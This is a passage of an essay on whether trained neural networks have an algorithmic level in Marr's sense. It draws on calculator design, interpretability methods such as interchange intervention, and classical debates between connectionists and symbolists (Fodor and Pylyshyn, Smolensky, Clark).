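# Do trained neural networks have an algorithmic level, or does interpretability supply one?

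## Levels of explanation and trained networks

An algorithm is a definite series of steps that turns an input into an output. Computer scientists and cognitive scientists usually distinguish an algorithm from the machinery that carries it out, and they often explain a machine's behaviour by stating its algorithm. This is harder for artificial neural networks, the systems behind present-day language models. Engineers train them on examples and never write down the steps, so anyone who wants an algorithm for such a network has to look for one afterwards.

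*The HP-35 Design* (Cochran, 2011) describes how the HP-35, a pocket scientific calculator that Hewlett-Packard introduced in 1972, adds numbers. The calculator stores each decimal digit as four bits and adds two numbers one digit at a time, in binary. If the sum of two digits exceeds nine, the circuit adds six, which turns the four bits back into a decimal digit, and stores a carry for the next column. For example, the binary sum of 7 and 5 is 1100, or twelve. Adding six gives 10010, whose last four bits represent 2 and whose leading 1 is the carry. Engineers specified this procedure before the chips existed, writing an equation for the output of every logic gate and checking the design in a computer simulation. The record is even fuller for a Texas Instruments calculator chip of the same decade. *Simulating a TI calculator with crazy 11-bit opcodes* recounts that the chip's patent prints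 its whole program, including addition, so readers can look up the algorithm it follows.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network went through 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with the right answers, 40,000 times, and learned to answer the remaining pairs correctly as well. The researchers represented each number as a list of 113 entries, all zero except one. Such a list has no digits, so the network had no columns to carry between, and nobody gave it a method. It learned one that relied on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers understood this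 method only in retrospect.

### Marr's three levels

The vocabulary for comparing these machines comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that fully understanding any information-processing system requires three kinds of explanation. His example was a supermarket cash register.

A computational-level explanation covers what a system computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, splitting them into two piles doesn't either, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition, so they determine what the register should compute, and we can work this out without examining its mechanism.

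The algorithmic level concerns which representations and steps the system uses. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII, and each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Arabic numerals make powers of ten easy to recognize but not powers of two, and binary does the reverse. The notation also limits which procedures work well. Adding the rightmost digits first and carrying works well with Arabic numerals, while multiplication in Roman numerals is hard under any procedure.

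The implementation level describes how physical parts carry out those steps, such as gears in an old cash register or transistors in a newer one. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register. Philosophers call the possibility of carrying out one algorithm with different parts multiple realizability. Marr also used the example of a standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe, which two builders had carried out in Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. Multiple realizability also holds one level up, since many algorithms compute the same function.

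The Texas Instruments chip illustrates the converse, that one piece of hardware can run several algorithms. Sinclair reprogrammed the chip, which had room for only 320 instructions, from a four-function calculator into a scientific one. This was possible because the program was stored separately from the circuits that executed it, whereas a trained network has no such separate program.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that the middle level is needed even when an engineer knows every part of a mechanism and how each part acts on the others. The behaviour follows from that knowledge, but the investigator would have to simulate one mechanism at a time. Designers and scientists want patterns of organisation that give the same result across many different sets of parts. In a common arrangement from cell biology, two components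 suppress each other. Under a broad range of conditions, any pair wired like this can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal drops well below that strength. This explanation also holds for gene networks, which had no designer, and so has some importance for trained networks.

### What training sets and what it leaves alone

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. The intermediate numbers it produces between an input and an output are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

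The calculation runs in layers. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed rule. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero. A unit with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives 3 and 2 gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it passes on 0. Transformers, the networks that dominate language modelling, alternate layers like this with attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Nanda and colleagues' network was a transformer with one block, made up of four attention heads followed by 512 units. Based on the dimensions they report, it had somewhat over 200,000 weights.

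Training is the search for good values for the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it. The engineer picks an architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers; a dataset; an objective, which is a formula L that scores how badly the network does on the data; and a learning rule. The usual learning rule is gradient descent, and its basic form fits on a line:

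θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

θₜ is the set of all the weights after t steps. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error, and η controls how far. The weights start at random values, and the update is repeated thousands or millions of times.

Gradient descent is an algorithm that people wrote, but it only governs how the weights change during training. The algorithm at issue here would describe what the finished network does with 100 and 50, and the engineer gave no instructions for that beyond the right answers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

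At Marr's computational level, the adding network adds modulo 113, which the engineers know because they chose the task. What a large language model computes is less clear. The implementation level consists of the weights and the arithmetic done with them. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) likewise places patterns of weights and activations at this level. One could also describe the processors that do the arithmetic, but the same weights can run on different processors, and the dispute is not about chips. The engineers supplied nothing for the algorithmic level, which lies between the other two.

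We can know what problem a system solves without knowing how it solves it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes a related point about human thought: a system of symbols and rules may correctly describe the problem people solve, while something more like a neural network solves it and only approximates the rules. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a trained network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They attribute the difficulty to the complexity of these records. Someone could have all 200,000 of the adding network's weights, and so its whole implementation, and still not know how it adds.

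### What interpretability researchers report

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three stages, in which researchers divide the network into components, propose what each component does, and test the proposals.

Interpretability researchers describe networks in terms of features, circuits and algorithms. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a researcher says the network's activations encode. Researchers use the word loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it may refer to a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a dictionary learned by a second network, or a node in a circuit, and attributes the looseness to real disagreement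 over the right level of analysis. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that a researcher says produces a particular behaviour.

Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example that contains a feature, a circuit and an algorithm. Given the sequence A B C A B, a small transformer with two layers of attention heads predicts C. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position holding C also carries the information "preceded by B". That information is a feature. A second head, working from the final B, searches for a position with this information, finds C and makes it the prediction. The two heads and the link between them form the circuit. The algorithm, which can be described without mentioning transformers, is to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

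How does anyone check such a story? Researchers lean on a few basic tools.

- **Ablation** removes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and looks at what the network can no longer do. If the predictions collapse without the first head, the head matters to them, though the collapse alone does not reveal what the head contributes.
- **Probing** trains a small classifier to read some property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which is compatible with the rest of the network never using it.
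- **Interchange intervention** replaces part of the network's internal state with the state that the same part has on another input, and then compares the output with a prediction.

The last of these needs an example because most of the later argument depends on it. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and a researcher suspects that one part of its state holds the carry from the ones column. The researcher runs 27 + 15, which has a carry, and copies that part. The researcher then runs 21 + 15, which has no carry and normally gives 36, but replaces the same part of the state with the copy. If the suspicion is right, the network should answer 46, because the ones column still gives 6 and the tens column gains an extra 1. Getting the specific wrong answer that the researcher predicted is better evidence than getting just any wrong answer. When the results of many such swaps match those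 expected from a proposed algorithm, researchers take the network to implement that algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea exact.

Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary for the behaviour and sufficient for it at the same time, and that circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour they are meant to explain. Some of the remaining variance may come from backup pathways or from parts of the network that handle unusual inputs. Researchers describing the network's algorithm have to decide whether to count these as part of it.

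### The two questions

Nobody specified an algorithm for a trained network, but that does not by itself settle whether the distinction between implementation and explanation applies to it. Marr developed the three levels for human vision, which nobody programmed either, and the mutual-suppression switch works in cells without a blueprint. But the calculator's specification let engineers tell a faulty chip from a wrong account of its algorithm, and a network needs some other way to make that distinction. If an HP-35 had shown 13 for 7 + 5, its engineers would have called the chip faulty and kept the rule about adding six. When a network departs from the algorithm that researchers have reported for it, there are at least two possible explanations. The network may be an imperfect realisation of that algorithm, or the researchers may have reported the wrong one. No earlier document decides between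 them, and until somebody says what could, it is reasonable to doubt whether "imperfect realisation" means anything.

The other question is whether an algorithm that researchers report for a network was there before the analysis. People in the field often talk as though it was. Sharkey and colleagues suggest, as one way of thinking about networks, that training finds parameters which "implement neural algorithms", with different parts learning different steps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares this kind of analysis to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. But a compiled program once had source code, so if two engineers reconstruct it differently, they can, at least in principle, find the original and see who came closer. The adding network has no original to find, so "there before the analysis" has to mean something else, presumably that the computation already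 had the structure the algorithm describes, and would have had it even if nobody had looked.

Researchers have not settled whether the computation has one such structure or several. Barez and colleagues observe that calling an attention head "a previous-token copier" may be a subjective choice, and so may describing a circuit in terms of attention rather than the underlying matrices. They ask whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description or accept several as valid, and they list this among the field's unsolved problems.

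## What it means to specify a cognitive level independently

The engineers of the HP-35 calculator could state how it would add before they had a chip. Classical cognitive scientists hoped to do something similar for minds. A theorist would state the steps of human thought in a vocabulary separate from biology's, and biologists would find out how neurons carry them out. Defenders of this classical picture meant several things at once when they called the cognitive level independent of the hardware.

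### Newell's levels

In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, described a computer as a stack of levels, with electronic devices at the bottom, then circuits, then logic gates working on bits, then programs working on symbols. Each level has a medium, such as voltages or bits, and components that process it. It also has rules for assembling the components and laws that determine how the assembled system behaves.

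Newell gave every level two definitions. The autonomous definition mentions no other level, which is why programmers can work without understanding circuits. The reductive definition builds each part of the level out of systems one level down. Newell regarded neither as more fundamental and thought it essential that both exist and agree. On this account, programmers can ignore the circuits only because someone else has made sure that the circuits match the autonomous definition.

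Newell also denied that every system has all the levels. Anything can be weighed, but "there is no way to abstract from an arbitrary electronic circuit" to a system of logic gates, because most circuits do nothing that can be described in 0s and 1s. Whether a system has a given level is therefore a fact about the system, and Newell insisted that levels are more than a point of view. Computers have these levels because of what Newell called technologies, which are routine ways of building a physical system to a specification. The system never matches its specification perfectly, and errors in the circuits cause behaviour that nobody can explain in terms of the program.

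Newell placed a knowledge level above the program, or symbol, level. At the knowledge level, an agent has goals, knowledge and possible actions, and follows one law: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. We use this law when we wonder why a friend hasn't arrived at a restaurant, since she promised to come and knows where it is. We can do this without knowing how her memory stores the address. The knowledge level corresponds roughly to Marr's computational level, and the symbol level to his algorithmic level. For Newell, knowledge specifies what a structure of symbols should be able to do.

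### Pylyshyn on functional architecture

In *Computation and cognition* (1980), Zenon Pylyshyn applied the same thinking to people and suggested that there is a natural domain of human functioning that scientists can describe entirely in symbolic or algorithmic terms.

Any such description has to start from some basic operations. The HP-35's rule about adding six treats adding two four-bit numbers and checking whether the result exceeds nine as basic. Pylyshyn called a system's ready-made operations its functional architecture, and a theorist's choice of which operations to include determines where the algorithm stops and the implementation starts. If comparing a number with nine is basic, the way the gates compare it is implementation, but if only single gates are basic, the comparison is itself a small algorithm. Pylyshyn wanted evidence to settle which operations are basic in people, because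 theorists who assume different ones will report different algorithms for the same behaviour. Researchers face the same choice with a trained network, where the basic operations could be single multiplications, units or whole attention heads.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In the 1980s, researchers called connectionists proposed to model the mind with networks of simple units, forerunners of today's neural networks. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such networks could at best explain how the mind is implemented. They considered a level cognitive if the system's states at that level represent the world. Connectionists also believed in representations, so the dispute was about whether representations have parts.

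Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. One rule covers every case because the machine responds to the form of the expression. The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites another node labelled "A". Only the label has parts, not the node itself, so an inference from "C and D" to C would need two more nodes and another connection.

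Their main argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity. They expect it in animals too, so that a creature able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn the reverse.
2. To think a thought is to have a mental representation that expresses it.
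3. If the representations of these two thoughts have the same parts, put together by the same rules, then anyone who can form one can form the other.
4. If each representation is a node without parts, nothing ties the two together. A network could have either node and lack the other.
5. A connectionist may stipulate that brains always contain both nodes, but then has to say what mechanism ensures it. The only mechanism known to do so is an architecture of structured symbols.
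6. So mental representations have parts, and mental processes respond to those parts.

The brain could still be a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and therefore a classical architecture. A network model would then explain how the brain runs its algorithms without changing the theory of those algorithms. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarises the result as a dilemma. Either a network only associates unstructured representations and explains too little of cognition, or it processes structured ones and is uninformative about cognition because it shows only how cognition is implemented.

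The fourth and fifth steps of the argument are the easiest to resist. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks. The appeal to the only known mechanism could also fail if someone found another. Even if the whole argument works, it would show only that representations have parts. Many different algorithms can operate on such representations, so systematicity narrows down the kind of architecture without determining the algorithm's steps.

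Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that engineers can hard-wire a classical machine's entire program, and that only the symbols the machine works on have to be explicit. On their account, then, the lack of a program separate from its arithmetic does not disqualify a trained network from following an algorithm.

### Four kinds of independence

The HP-35's algorithm was independent of its hardware in four ways. The algorithm came first, and the engineers built the chips to fit it. Anyone with the design documents could learn it without opening the case. It defined what counted as a fault, so an answer of 13 for 7 + 5 would have meant a bad chip. It could also explain the same answers on different hardware, because the rule about adding six works in any machine that stores decimal digits as four bits.

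These four go together so reliably in a calculator that they look like one property. In less tidy cases they come apart.

Suppose a firm runs an old payroll program but has lost the source code and has only the compiled version. The algorithm still came before the compiled program, but the firm no longer has an easy way of knowing it. Staff can learn something about it by running test cases, and more by timing them, because a program that searches a list from the top takes longer to find names near the bottom. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe relative speed on different inputs as a prime source of evidence for choosing between algorithms. But many algorithms would produce the same payslips, and some would have similar timings.

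Examining a program's inner workings helps most when investigators already know what the program is for. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, recalls a thought experiment in which travellers find an ordinary microcomputer on a distant planet and study it without knowing what it is. McClamrock remarks that an investigator who mistook a computer for a radio transmitter would attend to its clock frequencies and ignore the difference between the voltages that stand for 0 and 1.

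If the payroll program pays somebody twice, the staff know that this is an error because they know what a payroll should do. Running the same code on a second machine would show whether a broken chip was the cause. If the fault persists, either the programmer wrote a wrong step or the compiler mistranslated a correct one, and the staff would need the source code to be sure which. The firm therefore has one standard for the program's answers and a separate one for its steps, and if it lost the source code, it could still judge the answers by the first standard.

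### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1997) reports a harder case. Thompson used a reconfigurable chip, a 64 by 64 grid of cells in which software sets what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. A search program set the 1,800 bits that configured one 10 by 10 corner of the grid. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock for timing the tones, and a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, around 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

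The program started from fifty random settings, none of which could do the task at all, and tried each on the real chip. For each new generation, it kept the best setting and bred forty-nine more from the high scorers, with a few random changes to each. The last visible errors were gone by about generation 4,100, and Thompson took the final circuit from generation 5,000. The search lasted two to three weeks.

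To find out which cells mattered, Thompson forced cells to a constant output and checked whether performance fell. He could disable all but 32 of the 100 cells this way. Several of the remaining 32 had no connected path to the output. Forcing one of these to a constant severely degraded the circuit's performance, even though no other cell received its signal. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Other cells had effects so small that the automatic test missed them individually, and performance dropped noticeably only after the test had disabled them all.

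The circuit's performance also depended on its location and temperature. Moving the best design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, although another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance there. It did worse on a different chip of the same model, and heating or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies that the circuit could separate.

The manufacturer had built every cell to act as a logic gate, but in Thompson's words "the gates are not being used to 'do' logic". The circuit exploited continuous changes in voltage that digital designers take care to prevent. One can still draw its logic diagram, but a digital simulation never reproduced its behaviour. The circuit is a real but partial instance of Newell's circuit with no logic level, because later analysis showed how part of it turns a brief oscillation into a steady output. The core of the timing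 depended on a physical property of the chip that the analysis could not identify.

Thompson specified only the task in advance. His scoring formula rewarded a large difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, so the circuit's output could be judged against a standard, and a stray spike counted as an error. Nothing specified what steps the circuit should take, and no known account of how it measures time would apply to other hardware.

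### What a trained network keeps

Gradient descent, like Thompson's search, selects for results without specifying a method. There is therefore a standard for judging the adding network's answers but not its steps, because no one specified an algorithm before training.

In principle, we can learn about the network's algorithm from outside, but the evidence is weaker than it was for the payroll program. Patterns of error could support one algorithm over another. Timing helps little because a transformer like the adding network does the same number of multiplications for every pair of numbers.

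Unlike Thompson's circuit, a trained network can run on different processors with the same weights. It also has nothing like the cells that acted through the power supply, because everything that affects its output passes through arithmetic that researchers can record. Independence of the chip is therefore easy to achieve and shows little. The classicists' claim has to be that one algorithm explains the behaviour of networks with different weights, such as networks whose training started from different random values. Such an algorithm would have the generality that classicists wanted. If the only accurate description of a network depended on the exact values of its weights, the network would be more like Thompson's circuit. Knowing that training produced a network is not enough to tell which is the case.

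The variance that reported circuits leave unexplained is a counterpart to Thompson's cells with tiny effects. A researcher who removes components one at a time may find that each is dispensable and wrongly conclude that the whole set is too.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 remarks about labels apply even more strongly to trained networks. They observed that a network goes through the same changes of state whatever its nodes are called. They added in a footnote that labels can still affect a network's history, because designers wire the connections to respect what the labels mean. In a trained network, the labels don't influence the wiring either. A researcher who calls some part of the activations "preceded by B" chooses that name after the network has been wired and trained, so whether the name is correct must depend on how the network already behaves.

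### What did the designer's work for brains

Fodor and Pylyshyn, like Marr, applied their account to human beings, whom nobody designed. They drew conclusions about the structure of thought without having a blueprint or examining a brain. If that method is sound, the lack of a designer doesn't count against an algorithmic level in trained networks either, but we would still need to explain what took the designer's place.

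Classicists turned to computers for candidate algorithms. Fodor and Pylyshyn trace classical models to the machines of Turing and von Neumann. Newell says that the idea of a symbol system grew out of programming practice in AI, including list-processing languages. So the designers of machines did contribute indirectly, by providing the vocabulary that theorists then used to describe minds.

Classicists relied on idealisation to define what counts as an error. Most people can't make sense of "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although the rules of English grammar allow it. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland took such failures as a reason to doubt that unlimited embedding is essential to human computation. Fodor and Pylyshyn kept the rules and blamed limited memory. Their evidence was that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper, and that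 people easily follow the long sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. Fodor and Pylyshyn thus treated the grammar as the HP-35's engineers treated its specification, and attributed failures to follow it to the hardware.

But an engineer's specification has authority because the engineer decided what the machine should do. A linguist's grammar is a hypothesis, and if people depart from it, it may be false. Fodor and Pylyshyn's test for an idealisation is whether it leads to successful science in the long run. That test is reasonable but slow, and in the meantime a theorist can protect a bad hypothesis by attributing every failure to memory. The pencil and paper matter because they provide evidence about memory that doesn't depend on the grammar being right. Interpretability researchers who call a network an imperfect version of their algorithm need similarly independent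 evidence.

Classicists said less about how the brain got its architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded that connectionists explain how nature produces only systematic minds. Their own answer is that minds have a classical architecture, but this does not explain how nature produced that architecture.

They also held that symbols correspond to real physical structures in the brain, and that these structures cause behaviour. Behaviour alone can't confirm this, so someone would eventually have to examine the brain, but they said almost nothing was known about how cognitive processes map onto brain tissue. In Newell's terms, they had an autonomous definition of the cognitive level and no reductive one to check it against. Researchers who study trained networks have the opposite problem, because they have the complete lower level, including every weight, but lack an autonomous account of the level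 above to guide their search.

### McClamrock on counting levels

The discussion so far has treated the algorithmic level as one layer that a system either has or lacks, but McClamrock argues that Marr conflated two changes of description. One is a change of grain, where we break a component into smaller ones. The other is a switch between describing a part by its local properties and describing it by its role in the whole. The second can happen without the first. For example, a processor's instruction to store a register's contents at some address may set the carry digit of a sum at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another. We can describe the instruction as a store operation or by its role in the program without breaking it into smaller parts.

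McClamrock therefore treats Marr's three levels as three kinds of question about any layer of organisation. They ask how the processes at that layer are structured, what its parts contribute to the system as a whole, and how something below carries out the operations that are basic at that layer. The number of algorithmic layers in a system is then an empirical matter. It could be zero, and it is more than one in a computer running one simulated machine inside another. McClamrock sees little point in a 1985 dispute in which Rumelhart and McClelland and the psychologist Donald Broadbent each claimed the algorithmic level for their own kind of model, because both sides could have been describing algorithms at different levels of detail.

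The same could be true of a trained network. The account of how the two attention heads continue the sequence A B C A B can be correct alongside a finer account of the matrices inside each head. In McClamrock's terms, the finer account explains how the heads' operations are carried out, so we don't need to choose between the two accounts. This removes some of the worry that the choice of description is subjective, but it doesn't help when two accounts at the same level of detail attribute incompatible steps to the network.

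McClamrock requires a description to approximate the system's real behaviour over some normal range of conditions, so not every description is acceptable. A device that adds correctly except for overflow errors on enormous numbers is still well described as an adder, while one that makes such errors with anything above 7 probably isn't. McClamrock doubts that there is a general rule for how close the match must be. A calculator usually doesn't need one, because the designer's intentions settle the question. A researcher whose circuit accounts for 70% of the variance in a network's behaviour has to decide whether that is close enough without such intentions as a guide.

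## Connectionists on explaining a network after training

Connectionists in the 1980s trained networks that nobody had programmed, and then had to explain what the networks were doing. They mostly built these networks as theories of human memory and language, so their critics asked at which level these theories described a person. Interpretability researchers instead study the network for its own sake. Several of the old arguments apply to their work too, though some are stronger or weaker there.

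### Broadbent against Rumelhart and McClelland

In 1985, James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model of memory in which a network stores every experience as small changes to the same weights, so no unit or connection belongs to any one memory. The psychologist Donald Broadbent answered in *A question of levels* (1985). According to Rumelhart and McClelland's reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), he granted that the brain probably stores memories this way but considered it a fact about implementation. He held that psychologists should theorise at the computational level, where evidence from psychological experiments has no bearing on how memories are stored.

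Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had skipped the algorithmic level, where psychologists do most of their theorising. The rival to their account was John Morton's 1969 logogen model, which gives each word its own detector. The claim that each word has its own detector is about representations and steps, as is the claim that memories share their weights. Experiments provide evidence about such claims because they measure how long a task takes, how noise affects it and which problems people find hard, all of which can differ between two algorithms that compute the same function.

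Broadbent had also argued that distributed systems can compute only what systems with separate storage can also compute. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this kind of equivalence too weak to matter. Two sorting programs may produce the same output for every list, even though one's running time grows exponentially with the length of the list and the other's grows only slightly faster than the length.

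Their main evidence was that people recognise a word more easily when they have met it recently, and that the benefit depends partly on whether the word comes back in the same form. Logogen theorists had explained this by adding detectors, such as separate ones for heard and printed words. In the distributed model, any change that alters the internal pattern of activity alters the benefit, so nobody has to decide how many detectors a word has. Broadbent pointed out that a theory with separate storage could also do without the extra detectors. Rumelhart and McClelland accepted that the two kinds of model would be hard to tell apart by experiment, but they denied that matching predictions make one model an implementation of the other, since two rival theories can make the same predictions about the cases tested so far.

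Other critics suggested that the logogen model might be like a program in Pascal, a high-level language, and the network like the assembly code, or elementary machine instructions, that a compiler produces from it. Both would then describe the same process, and Pascal would be the easier way to describe it. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that Pascal and assembly code correspond exactly only when somebody wrote the Pascal first and compiled it. Compiled Pascal programs are a small fraction of the assembly programs that a person could write. A program written directly in assembly code might have no exact Pascal equivalent, and in science there is "presumably no compiler" to make two levels of description match.

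Rumelhart and McClelland's compiler argument applies directly to trained networks, because gradient descent has no source program to translate. But the lack of a compiler means only that an exact match with a higher-level program isn't guaranteed. A programmer working in assembly code could still happen to write code that matches a Pascal program line for line, and we would have to examine the code to find out. Rumelhart and McClelland also made the stronger claim that no theory built from units like logogens can state the real algorithms of memory precisely. The lack of a compiler doesn't establish this claim, which needs evidence about memory, such as cases where people behave as if a word had half a logogen. The distributed model allows such cases and the logogen model doesn't.

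Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that Broadbent was partly right, since their model describes memory in finer detail than Morton's, and they suggested that the algorithmic level may contain many sublevels. McClamrock later concluded that both sides could have been describing algorithms at different levels of detail. This follows if the coarser description is exactly true at its own level of detail. But Rumelhart and McClelland thought it was only roughly true, and if so, the two theories conflict wherever the coarser one is inaccurate.

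### Smolensky on rules as approximations

Paul Smolensky, who had worked with them, turned this idea of a roughly true upper level into a general position in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He distinguished two ways of performing a task. A beginner in physics consciously applies memorised rules one after another, while an expert often just sees the answer, much as a native speaker hears that a sentence is wrong. Classical theorists assumed that the expert unconsciously runs the same kind of rules, using the same concepts as the beginner. Smolensky kept this picture for conscious rule-following but rejected it for intuition.

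Smolensky held that the units of a network stand for details finer than ordinary concepts. For example, a network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained to turn English verbs into their past tenses had no unit for "go". It represented the verb as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which stood for a small phonetic detail, such as a rounded sound with a particular kind of sound on either side. Smolensky called the level of these units subconceptual and the level of words and everyday concepts conceptual. Exact equations govern the units, but an analyst can usually work out only approximately how the patterns that stand for concepts affect one another.

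Smolensky's central hypothesis is therefore that a complete, formal and precise account of intuition is generally feasible only at the subconceptual level. Accounts in terms of concepts and rules can still be useful, but each will leave out some of the processing, describe it loosely, or hold only under idealised conditions.

The past-tense network gives an example. Many children say "went" correctly, later switch to "goed", and eventually return to "went". If a child has stored the rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", it is odd that she loses it. In a network, the weights that produce "went" also have to produce the past tense of every other verb. They work well enough while the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular. As the network learns more regular verbs, the connections that favour "-ed" grow strong enough to override "went", until further practice builds connections that cancel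 the ending for "go". The stages are easy to describe as rules gained and lost, but the weights explain why one stage gives way to the next.

Smolensky compared the two levels to classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the motion of ordinary objects very well and are much easier to use than quantum theory, but physicists can use quantum theory to work out when Newton's laws fail. Smolensky wanted connectionists to work out in the same way where symbolic rules hold, and to explain why. He expected rules to match a network closely when it models conscious rule-following, and only roughly when it models intuition.

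When a machine implements an algorithm, the algorithm alone predicts what the machine will do as long as nothing breaks, so the user of a working calculator can ignore its transistors. A rule that only approximates a system, in the sense meant here, will sometimes fail even when nothing in the system is broken. A child who says "goed" has no broken part, and neither does a network that makes the same mistake. When a network departs from a rule that approximates it, the error is in the rule, whereas a departure from a rule it implements is a fault in the network.

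Smolensky also argued that anyone who wants to predict a system's behaviour can ignore everything below the highest level that has an exact description. That level is the program itself in a conventional program, and the units in the networks he had in mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge that networks merely implement symbolic theories therefore amounts to a prediction that someone will find an exact symbolic description of those networks. Smolensky accepted that such a discovery would be "a genuine defeat" for the research he was defending.

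He gave little weight to the fact that conventional computers and networks can simulate each other. A computer can run any network as a program, but the symbols in that program stand for weights and activations, and none stands for a verb. So a trained network always has an algorithm for its arithmetic, but that doesn't mean it has one that operates on what its activations represent, which is the kind interpretability researchers hope to report.

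Applied strictly, the test would imply that almost no trained network has an algorithm worth stating, because hardly any higher-level description of a network is exact, as its weights are. But Smolensky also likened the explanation of rules by units to the explanation of thermodynamics by the mechanics of molecules. The laws relating heat and pressure are approximate too, but they hold very reliably and apply to gases made of quite different molecules, so a list of molecular positions wouldn't replace them. An approximate algorithm could be similarly valuable for a network if it held widely enough and researchers could say where it stops holding. Reported circuits that leave part of a behaviour unexplained don't yet meet that standard.

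Connectionists kept to roughly this view. *Commentary on Anderson and Lebiere*, a later defence of connectionism, accepts that a symbolic level exists and that models at that level are sometimes useful approximations, but denies that the principles of cognitive processing belong there.

### Clark's reversal of Marr's order

Marr advised researchers to analyse the task first and let that analysis guide the search for an algorithm. The philosopher Andy Clark thought connectionists had reversed this order. He started from the competence theory, which describes the structure of a solution without specifying a particular algorithm. A grammar is the usual example, since many procedures for producing sentences could fit the same grammar.

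Classical theorists expect the mind's processing to draw on explicit or tacit knowledge of the competence theory. Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, contrasted two ways of rejecting this view. On the "Newtonian" account, which he took from Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but knowledge of the theory doesn't produce that behaviour. On the "rogue" account, one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, does embody the theory. Both accounts could be true of one person doing multiplication. Someone may recall 7 × 8 but work out 47 × 68 by the school method. The rules of that method predict both answers, but the person follows them only for the second. So a rule can predict a network's answers without being part of how the network reaches them.

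Clark developed the methodological side in his book *Associative Engines* (1993). Green (1994), a psychologist who reviewed the book, describes its argument as "an inversion of the traditional explanatory process". Classical theorists start with abstract principles and look for mechanisms that could carry them out, whereas connectionists start with examples of the behaviour and train a network to reproduce them, without assuming any principles behind them. They analyse the network's activity statistically only after training, to find out what principles describe its performance.

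In a later essay, *Dealing in Futures*, Clark wrote that the habit of starting from a symbolic competence theory rests on "illegitimate assumptions", and that connectionist work challenges the usefulness of distinguishing algorithm from implementation. Classical theorists had mostly tried to discover or guess the mind's representations, and treated the job as nearly finished once they had a list. Clark wanted to explain how learning produces those representations. In *Interactive effects of explicit emergent structure*, French and Thomas (2015) find a related gap in Marr, who says very little about how an algorithmic level might emerge from neurons. They suggest that emergent rules are "semi-autonomous" from the processes that generate them.

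Green asked why anyone who didn't already believe in connectionism should assume that the bottom level is a connectionist network. This is a serious objection to a theory of the human mind, but it doesn't apply to a trained network, because its engineers know exactly what the bottom level is. Clark's method therefore suits present-day networks better than it suited the people he was writing about.

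The reversal is also less complete than it sounds, since engineers still choose the task before training and only the algorithm comes last.

### What stayed the same in NETtalk

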